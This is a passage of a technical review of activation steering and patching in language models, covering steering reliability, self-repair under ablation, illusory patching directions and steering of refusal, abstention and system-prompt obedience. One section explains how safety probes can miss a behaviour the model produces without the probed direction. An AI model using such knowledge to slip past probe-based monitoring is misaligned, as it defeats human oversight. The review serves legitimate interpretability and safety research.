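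Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the jump between them. When they held the MLP outputs constant along the line, the plateaus disappeared, whereas holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without its usual normalisation, so normalisation isn't needed to produce them. One proposed explanation, from *Interim research report* (2024), is that later layers correct small errors, as a digital circuit restores a slightly wrong voltage to 0 or 1.

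On a plateau, the gradient can badly underestimate the effect of a larger push. Suppose a push of size $s$ moves the output along the curve $1/(1 + e^{-2(s-5)})$. The slope at $s = 0$ predicts that a push of 5 will change the output by 0.0005, but the actual change is 0.5. With saturation, the gradient overestimates the effect, because the slope is steep at first and the output then stops responding.

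These experiments moved between two activations that the model had produced. Steering often creates activations that no text would produce, and these may have no plateau around them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE features and found none of the plateaus that surround real ones. If later layers correct errors only near activations that text produces, a strong push may make the model more sensitive to the push's side effects. Nobody has shown that this is why steered text loses fluency.

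### When a straight line leaves the concept behind

A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, but some concepts lie along curves. When a language model answers questions about days of the week, its average activations for the seven days form a rough ring in calendar order. If the ring were a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between two days separated by an angle $\Delta\theta$ would be $\cos(\Delta\theta/2)$ from the centre. Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a circle apart, so their midpoint would be only 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.8 from every day, whereas a path around the ring would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

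Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. They used questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. *Manifold steering* moves the activation along this curve.

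They tested 50 points on each path and measured how far the output probabilities $p$ were from those the model produces without steering. To do this, they fitted a second curve through the average outputs for each answer and took the smallest value of

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

over all distributions $q$ on that curve. The table gives the average distance along the path.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
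|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from each value to its neighbour, whereas steering along the straight line made it jump between distant values. Near the middle of the straight line, the model sometimes assigned higher probability to tokens unrelated to the task than to relevant ones.

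Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would move the output smoothly from one answer to another. These paths followed the curve of natural activations more closely than straight lines did, although the search did not require this. For weekdays, the curve of natural activations explained 77% of the variation in position, compared with 42% for a straight line.

The approach also works in more than one dimension. In one task, the model read a random walk over words arranged in a five-by-five grid. The researchers fitted a surface to its activations and could then move its prediction along a row or column with little change in the other coordinate. They also trained a small network to predict video of a car in a valley. Steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight line produced a blurred car that suddenly appeared at its destination.

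However, both paths begin and end at the same activations, so the curve's advantage is limited to the states in between. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Friday" can use a straight line of the right length. The curve helps with intermediate values, or when the right length is unknown. Manifold steering also requires known values in a known arrangement, which exist for age but not for honesty.

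### A ring or seven separate states

A path around the ring may still pass through activations that don't represent anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday experiment but steered at layer 2. Equal steps around the ring now changed the output little near each day and much more between days. Steering at layer 28 gave smoother changes, probably because few layers remained to sharpen the differences. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw may therefore be due to the layer they steered at.

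Gupta and colleagues tested whether the stretch between Monday and Tuesday represents the time of day, as it might if the ring were continuous. Late hours shifted activations towards the next day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering up to halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

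The parts of the ring between days did not represent uncertainty either. When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed lined up with one of the days. In natural text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues removed that shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

The researchers inferred that activations between the clusters are unusual partly from the model's high sensitivity there, and they acknowledge that sensitivity may not be a reliable sign. Weekdays are also separate categories, whereas activations for ages or colours may be spread more evenly along their curves. The results therefore cast doubt on steering towards "halfway between Monday and Tuesday", but not on manifold steering in general.

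### One vector, many prompts

Even at a moderate strength, the same vector can promote the target behaviour on one prompt and suppress it on another. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this on 40 multiple-choice datasets with two chat models. For each prompt, they added the mean-difference vector at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the logit difference between the answer that shows the target behaviour and the other answer, and fitted a line to the results. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the prompts, which means that steering had the reverse of its intended effect.

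A multiple of 1 moves an activation by the average difference between examples with and without the behaviour, so the reversals occurred at ordinary strengths.

The answer format was part of the cause. A vector might push towards "Yes" as well as towards the behaviour, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the answers in the training data. If the behaviour contributes +1 to the logit difference and "Yes" contributes 1.5, the total is +2.5 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and −0.5 when "No" does. The vector then steers the model away from the behaviour on half the prompts, although its average effect is +1. Such biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

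In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of prompts across 36 datasets, and on 3% to 50% of prompts in individual datasets. If effects across prompts are normally distributed with mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the share of reversals is $\Phi(-\mu_e/\sigma_e)$, so a share of one third would mean that the standard deviation is about 2.3 times the mean. As long as effects grow in proportion to strength, stronger steering makes the reversals larger but no less common.

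Braun and colleagues found two signs that a vector would work reliably. One was agreement between the individual differences that make up the mean difference, and the other was clear separation of the two classes along it. They tested only Llama-2-7B, but Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. They measured separation by a signal-to-noise ratio,

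$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and the denominator is the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with the average effect of steering was 0.76, and it stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

This correlation need not conflict with the finding that the best detector is seldom the best steering direction, because that finding compares different directions for one concept, while Bhattarai and Alhanai compare mean differences for many concepts. The correlation may also partly reflect vector length. If the vectors aren't rescaled, a longer mean difference gives both a higher ratio and a stronger intervention for the same multiplier. Bhattarai and Alhanai average their measure over prompts, so it doesn't show how many prompts had a reversed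 effect.

The effect of a steering vector also varies with the instructions in the prompt. When Tan and colleagues applied their vectors to prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, the vectors often still worked, but less well on average. They transferred best when the model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts, which limits their use for producing a behaviour the model rarely shows.

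The effect of steering an SAE feature also depends on context. In Ronge and colleagues' tests, suppressing a feature labelled "references to coffee" made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. The feature evidently responded to the letters "coff", although its label would have seemed correct in tests limited to drinks.

### What a single strength or layer can show

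The best layer to steer also varies. In selected examples, without measuring rates, Ronge and colleagues had the most success in the middle layers of Llama. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering late layers had little effect. But Arad and colleagues had earlier found the most promising features in the last third of Gemma 2. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes layers where a concept is already present in a nonlinear form but adding a mean difference has no effect.

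Failing to steer a model with a representation at one layer and strength is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use that representation. The strength may have been in a range that barely changes the output, or opposite effects on different prompts may have cancelled out in the average. Testing several layers and a range of strengths, and reporting results for each prompt, makes a null result more informative, though redundant copies of the information could still hide the representation's use.

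Success at a very high strength is equally weak evidence that the model uses the representation. A researcher could steer along the row of the output matrix that produces "joy". If the push were strong enough, normalisation would remove the prompt's influence and the model would probably write "joy" repeatedly, even if its activations never vary along that direction in ordinary use. A better test keeps the push within the range that activations cover along the direction on natural text. Pushes of that size had almost no effect for the function vectors that Shih and colleagues studied.

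## Interventions that mislead about what the model uses

Even at a sensible strength, an intervention can mislead about how a model works. Ablation can leave the output unchanged even though the model uses what the experimenter removed, and patching can change the output through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary text.

### How later components hide an ablation

When researchers ablate part of a language model, the behaviour often changes less than the part's own contribution would suggest, an effect called *self-repair*. An early example came from GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablated them, other heads contributed more. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of the 7-billion-parameter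 Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced self-repair partly to normalisation, which scales up what remains when an ablation shortens the activation, and partly to late neurons that oppose an earlier component. They thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of it.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that there is one main mechanism, in which some later components oppose an earlier one all the time rather than reacting to damage. In their account, ablating the earlier component removes what the later ones were opposing, so the opposition stops.

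Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, which here is 2. Removing the first neuron's signal removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 3. An experimenter who expected a fall of 5 would conclude that the model had compensated for 2 of the lost 5, although the later neuron followed the same rule throughout.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had to vary the signal gradually. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. If a neuron has value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then setting it to $v$ gives a *dose* of

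$$\lambda(v) = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}.$$

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value, −1 if it takes the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements.

Standard ablations can give unexpectedly large doses on this scale. If a neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, a much stronger push towards "false" than the false statement itself produces. Setting the neuron to its mean over a balanced dataset gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can still be large for pairs on which the neuron's two values are close.

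In versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the True-or-False answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to different doses and measured how much each of 81 later units, such as single neurons, contributed to the right answer. They fitted a straight line to each unit's contribution:

$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

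A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the unit opposes the core neurons' signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units, and negative for 52 of them. One Gemma neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to 3.9 as the dose fell. Contributions changed roughly linearly with dose, since lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. If units switched on only when the signal disappeared, their contributions would have stayed flat and then risen. The size of $\gamma$ also correlated with how closely the unit's input weights matched the core neurons' output, at 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes in the cases checked.

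In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same kind of line, all with negative slopes. The rest of the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the share of units that oppose the core may differ elsewhere.

If this account is right, an ablation correctly measures a component's net influence and misleads only someone who wants to know what the component itself contributes. Self-repair would also differ from the compensation in monkeys, which grew over a session. But steady opposition can't explain every null result. In the earlier example where the output is the median of three copies, no copy opposes another, and changing one copy still has no effect.

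### Sufficient but not necessary

A representation is *sufficient* for a behaviour in some context if adding it produces the behaviour, and *necessary* if removing it stops the behaviour. Two simple rules show how these two tests can disagree. Suppose a model holds two copies of a concept and its output is either 0 or 1.

| Rule | Remove one copy when both are present | Add one copy when neither is present |
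|---|---|---|
| Output is 1 if either copy is present | no change | output rises to 1 |
| Output is 1 only if both are present | output falls to 0 | no change |

The model uses both copies under either rule, but ablation detects this only under the second rule, and adding a copy detects it only under the first.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found a similar difference in a real model, the 24-layer Qwen 3.5-2B. Srivastav recorded activations for parallel English and Chinese sentences and chose the principal component that best separated the two languages. Steering along this direction reliably changed the language of the answer. When the model would otherwise write Chinese, steering at layer 18 cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.3%.

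Removing the direction in early or middle layers left the share near 89%, but removing it at the last layer lowered the share to 17.6%. So the model doesn't need the direction at every layer where it is present, perhaps because later layers can recover the language from the prompt or from other directions. Srivastav interprets the last-layer result as a fallback to English and does not conclude that this one direction is strictly necessary. The ablation set the projection onto the direction to its average over both languages, which removes the preference for Chinese without adding one for English.

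In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), Bal studied a small artificial network whose concepts were known in advance. The network compressed 32 concepts into eight dimensions and learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its activations and matched each learned concept to the SAE feature with the closest direction. In the better SAE, all 22 matches had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two of the matched features had similarities above 0.999 but were inactive whenever their concept was present, so ablating them had no effect.

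Both cases arose because the network had placed two concepts in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single feature for the line, and its ReLU let the feature become active for only one of the concepts. Steering the feature backwards still produced the second concept, affecting it 203 times as much as other concepts on average in one case and 310 times as much in the other. Removing the whole direction, instead of the feature's value, would have erased the second concept, because the activation still extended along that line. Ablating an SAE feature can therefore have no effect even when the model uses the feature's direction.

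Bal also tested a deliberately poor autoencoder, where three of the 18 features that passed the 0.90 threshold were inactive in this way. In the abstract, Bal reports that up to 77% of features that pass the threshold are inactive, based on an earlier run. But that figure is 17 out of all 22 best matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. With a published SAE for GPT-2 Small and a looser threshold of 0.5, one in seven of the features that passed was inactive.

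Results like these have led to calls for stricter tests of safety probes. A forum post in April 2026 proposed a necessity check, in which developers also remove a probe's direction and confirm that the behaviour changes. Its author tested refusal and sycophancy in four families of models. Steering worked every time, but removal sometimes failed or had the wrong effect. In Gemma-2, removing the mean difference for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. When the mean difference was corrected for the largest source of variation within each class, removing the corrected direction lowered the rate by 17 points. The post also gives a rule for choosing between the two directions, but the rule may not work on other behaviours because its threshold was set using the same 22 tests.

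A direction can fail this check and still steer the model's behaviour, as the language direction probably does in the middle layers of Qwen. The check matters more for monitoring than for steering, because if a model can produce a behaviour without a direction, a probe that reads that direction may miss the behaviour. Redundancy and steady opposition can also make a direction fail, so a failure is a reason to investigate further.

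### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. This can happen even though patching gives the activation a projection that the model produced on another input, which makes it seem safer than adding a large vector.

Their example is a network with three hidden values. For a concept $c$ that is 0 or 1, the hidden state is $(c, 0, c)$ and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The first value equals $c$ but has no effect on the output. Changing the second value would change the output, but it is always zero for these inputs, so the concept affects the output only through the third.

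Now take the state for $c = 1$ and patch it into a run with $c = 0$ along the diagonal of the first two values, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two projections onto $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and 0, so the patched state is

$$(0,0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1, exactly as if the concept had changed.

| Part replaced | State after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
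| First value | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Second value | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Diagonal of the first two | $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ | 1 |
| The opposite diagonal, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$ | −1 |
| First two values together | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Third value | $(0, 0, 1)$ | 1 |

Patching a model's activations along a direction can change its behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose one value in the activations varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while a second value can affect the output but normally stays constant. A direction that combines the two varies with the input because of the first value and affects the output because of the second. Patching along this direction changes both values together, so a difference in the first value between two inputs shifts the second value, which then changes the output.

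Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the name task, where the model has to keep track of which of the two names comes first. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to look for a direction carrying this information. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the expected answer. They searched the hidden activation of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. This activation has 3,072 dimensions and the MLP's output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model.

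For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, where they counted a component as unread if the three main name-mover heads did not use it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
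|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the unread part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues expect most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components to contain an illusory direction, because a layer needs to meet only weak conditions to contain one. They found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

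They also showed that a common way of editing facts in a model is approximately equivalent to this kind of patch in some layers of GPT-2 XL. This would explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. An edit's success therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer. They don't regard the edit itself as faulty, since its purpose is to change the model.

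### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that natural activations vary in many directions that the next layer ignores, so even a direction that the model uses will usually have a component along those ignored directions.

They illustrate this with the three-value network. Its third value, $(0, 0, 1)$, carries the signal, but only the part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ lies along the output weights. Patching with that part alone keeps 20% of the effect, so the test would reject a correct direction. The corresponding part of the illusory diagonal keeps 40%. These results depend on leaving the parts at their reduced lengths. When scaled to unit length, both have the full effect. Neither version of the test can identify the correct direction in this network,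 because the network has a single output and so reads only one direction. The example is therefore weak evidence against the test in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 result is that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction while behaviour hardly changes. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size matters because several components contribute to the answer, and three with this effect would be enough to change it.

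For the experiments on facts, the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way can simply copy over the other prompt's answer. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the illusion seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

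The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching in the MLP changed the answer in about 4% of cases, and patching in the residual stream changed it in 70%. They disagree about whether the MLP contains two real signals that cancel out or no signal. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely, because it would have to happen in nearly every such layer. But they concede that nobody has defined a "true" explanation, and that their own depends on treating attention heads and MLPs as separate units. In the small network, rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the real one.

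### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching the whole activation gives a reference that doesn't depend on how one defines an illusion. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two activations, $g$ the gradient of the output, and $P$ the projection onto the part that a researcher patches. For small changes, the effects of the part and the remainder add up to the effect of the whole:

$$g^\top \Delta = g^\top P\Delta + g^\top (I - P)\Delta$$

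*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this to explain why patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. This can happen only if patching the remainder changes the output in the opposite direction. In the three-value network, the two diagonals contribute 1 and −1, so patching both gives 0.

On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, directions found by DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole activations. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the standard training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They repeated this comparison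 in 14 models.

A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation without being entirely illusory. In the name task, the residual-stream direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation, but it passed the test for unread parts.

Researchers need to know the right route to measure how often a patch succeeds by the wrong one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on every prompt in the test set but could produce the expected answer after an unusual intervention. Liu and Chen then switched them off to see which successes depended on them. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" came mainly through the planted pathway.

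Checking whether the patched activation looks unusual may not catch these cases. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often produce unusual activations, but that this can be harmless. In Liu and Chen's pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than guessing at identifying interventions that succeeded by the wrong route, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46.

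Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each neuron in those layers to the range of values it normally takes when the model gives the same answer, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This identified interventions that succeeded by the wrong route with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when that route pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When the route used an unusual combination of normal values, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

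In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen, about 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement, but only after Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the real signal. The problem therefore seems uncommon in ordinary patching and more common when an optimiser cannot use those directions. These figures could be too low, because the test is unreliable for unusual combinations.

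### Choosing controls

Steering with a random vector of the same length tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. At layer 18 of Qwen, Srivastav's language direction raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. This shows that vector length alone doesn't explain the effect, but the test is easy to pass because models are less sensitive to random directions. Matching the two vectors by the KL divergence they cause on unrelated text is a stricter test, because the random vector then usually has to be longer.

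Testing an intervention in both directions can expose a vector that promotes "True" on every prompt. Swapping a value from a true statement into a false one should make "True" more likely, and the reverse swap should make it less likely. Such a vector passes only the first test. Removing the representation as well as adding it helps to show whether the behaviour depends on it, not only whether it can produce the behaviour.

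The most specific control is an *interchange intervention*, which uses activation patching to test a stated causal model. The researcher first writes down this causal model, a simple algorithm that the language model might follow, then predicts what would happen if one of the algorithm's variables took its value from another input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind the method.

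For the name task, the algorithm could be "find out whether the first or second name is repeated, then give the other one". In the prompt about Mary and John, the second name is repeated, so the answer is "Mary". In another prompt, Anna and Tom go to the park and Anna gives away a ball, so the first name is repeated and the answer is "Tom". If a direction carries only the position of the repeated name, patching it from the Anna and Tom prompt into the Mary and John prompt should change "Mary" to "John". If the answer becomes "Tom" instead, the direction has carried over the other prompt's answer, which was Wu and colleagues' concern about the experiments on facts.

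The usual score is the share of such predictions that come true on new prompts. It records only which answer the model ranks first, so it can hide an effect that is far too large, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note. The method for locating the variable also has to be simple, because a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm, according to a proof by Sutter and colleagues that Liu and Chen cite. With such a mapping, a perfect score gives no information about how the model works.

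## Steering honesty, instruction following and other safety-relevant behaviour

Refusing harmful requests is the best-known safety-relevant behaviour that steering can change. Results for other behaviours are more mixed. Some directions changed behaviour a lot at low steering strength, while others that were just as easy to read from the model's activations had no useful effect.

### Obeying the developer or the user

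Developers give a chat model standing instructions in a *system prompt*. If a user's message contradicts these instructions, the model is supposed to follow the developer. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, using 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. A program checked which instruction each answer followed. When given only one instruction, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

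A probe on Llama's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 97%. A classifier given only which instructions conflicted and how the prompt phrased them reached 80%.

The researchers then steered Llama on four of the conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". They put each instruction in the system prompt in turn, which gave eight conditions with 96 answers each. Because strong steering often produced broken text, they counted only readable answers.

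| Direction, at layer 12 | Readable answers that follow the system prompt |
|---|---|
| No steering | 13.2% |
| Direction that separates the outcomes best | 15.6% |
| Probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

The direction that best separated the classes was a mean difference corrected for within-class covariance, so its failure fits the earlier finding that the best detectors tend to steer poorly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the uncorrected mean difference, which might have matched the average of the probes.

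Averaging probably helps because each probe mixes a part shared by all the conflicts with details of its own conflict. Suppose each probe is proportional to $s + f_c$, where the shared part $s$ has length 1 and the details $f_c$ have length 2 and are perpendicular to $s$ and to the other probes' details. The cosine between one probe and $s$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + 4} = 0.45$. Averaging four probes shrinks the details to length 1 and raises the cosine to $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$. To push equally far along $s$, a single probe would need about 1.6 times the strength of the average, and it would also push much further along its own details.

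For lists and greetings, the average direction made the model follow the system prompt whichever of the two conflicting instructions it contained, so the direction didn't simply promote one format. For JSON and tense, it worked in only one of the two arrangements. When the system prompt asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, 85% of readable answers followed the system prompt, but almost none did when the instructions were swapped. A push towards ordinary prose would explain the JSON result just as well as a push towards obeying the system prompt.

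Some apparent successes were broken text. With one probe trained on all the conflicts together, the checking program counted 27.6% of answers as following the system prompt, although 98.3% of all answers were repetition loops. Filtering out loops doesn't remove every false success. In one example, the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user for the past, and the steered answer began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The program recorded this as present tense because it found no past-tense verbs.

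All four conflicts concern format or style. Nobody has shown that the same direction would make Llama follow a developer's safety rule when a user asks it to break the rule.

### Admitting ignorance

Sadeghi and Becker studied whether a model guesses or abstains on questions it can't answer correctly. They used 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, with prompts that allowed "I don't know". For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and five random samples. When none of these six answers was correct, they called the error *uncertain* if at most two samples matched the most likely answer, and *confident* if at least four did.

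They steered towards "unknown", using the mean difference in activations between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was. The table shows by how many percentage points this raised the share of questions on which the model abstained. Steering along the random direction caused the same KL divergence on neutral text.

| Original answer | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
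|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answer | +7 | +3 | +1 |

In Gemma, steering replaced roughly 60 of 328 uncertain errors and 12 of 576 confident ones with abstentions, while losing 5 of 644 correct answers. The benefit outweighs the loss, but nearly all the confident errors remain, and these are the ones a user would be least likely to notice by checking for hesitation or asking the same question twice.

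The direction may represent declining to answer more than lacking knowledge. The models had already abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions with no correct answer, so the mean difference mostly separates questions the model declines from questions it gets right. The uncertain answers were also easy to change. When Sadeghi and Becker steered more strongly along a random direction, the models again abstained on far more uncertain errors than confident ones.

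Steering did not help the model recall facts that it could sometimes produce. On questions where the first answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was right, steering corrected 3% to 11% of first answers, compared with 6% to 9% for a random direction.

A probe was useful here for deciding when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that a probe flagged, and compared this with steering every question at a weaker strength that lost as many correct answers. The selective method produced more abstentions on uncertain errors in all three models: 29 points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

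### Getting the answer right

It is harder to make a model answer correctly than to make it abstain. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. On logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the answer would be right. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens gave an AUROC of only 0.515.

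Much of this signal may reflect how hard the puzzle is. On a second set of puzzles, token probabilities and simple facts about the question together predicted success as well as the probe did. But difficulty can't explain all of the signal, because when the model gave both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including a probe's weights, the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, the gradient of a probe's score, and three trained adapters, which are small modules that learn what to add to the activations. Steering changed the outputs, but no method consistently raised the success rate. One adapter was trained with a reward for success. Its reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

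These tests were small, and the directions came from older probes rather than the one applied to early reasoning. Kirin also cites work by Sun and colleagues, who improved answers to long problems by steering along the path that activations take during reasoning. So correctness may be steerable to some extent, but probably with difficulty. A model can abstain on any question in the same few words, but a fixed vector can't supply the specific inferences needed to solve a particular logic puzzle.

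The probe may also have detected a symptom of failure rather than a cause. In the second set of puzzles, it scored the right answer higher in 76% of pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, but in only 52% of the other pairs. If rushed reasoning is often wrong, a probe can predict errors by detecting haste, but slowing the model down may not lead it to include the step it missed.

A similar probe did help in choosing which finished answers to trust. When Kirin used a probe on the full reasoning to select the top-scoring 70% of answers, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when it selected them using features such as length and token probability.

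### Taking risks after gains and losses

People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a loss they have realised by selling. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether language models do the same. Across 25 models, larger realised losses led to bigger bets, the opposite of the human pattern.

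They then computed the mean difference between "realised" and "paper" prompts at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, using 756 matched pairs. They steered the model with this difference while it chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New pairs where the "realised" prompt has the higher projection | 91.1% |
| The same for prompts that ask for a bet or investment | 80.6% |
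| Average change in the bet when steering towards "realised" | +7 to +15 francs |
| Average change in the bet when steering towards "paper" | +12 francs |
| Median change in either direction | 0 |

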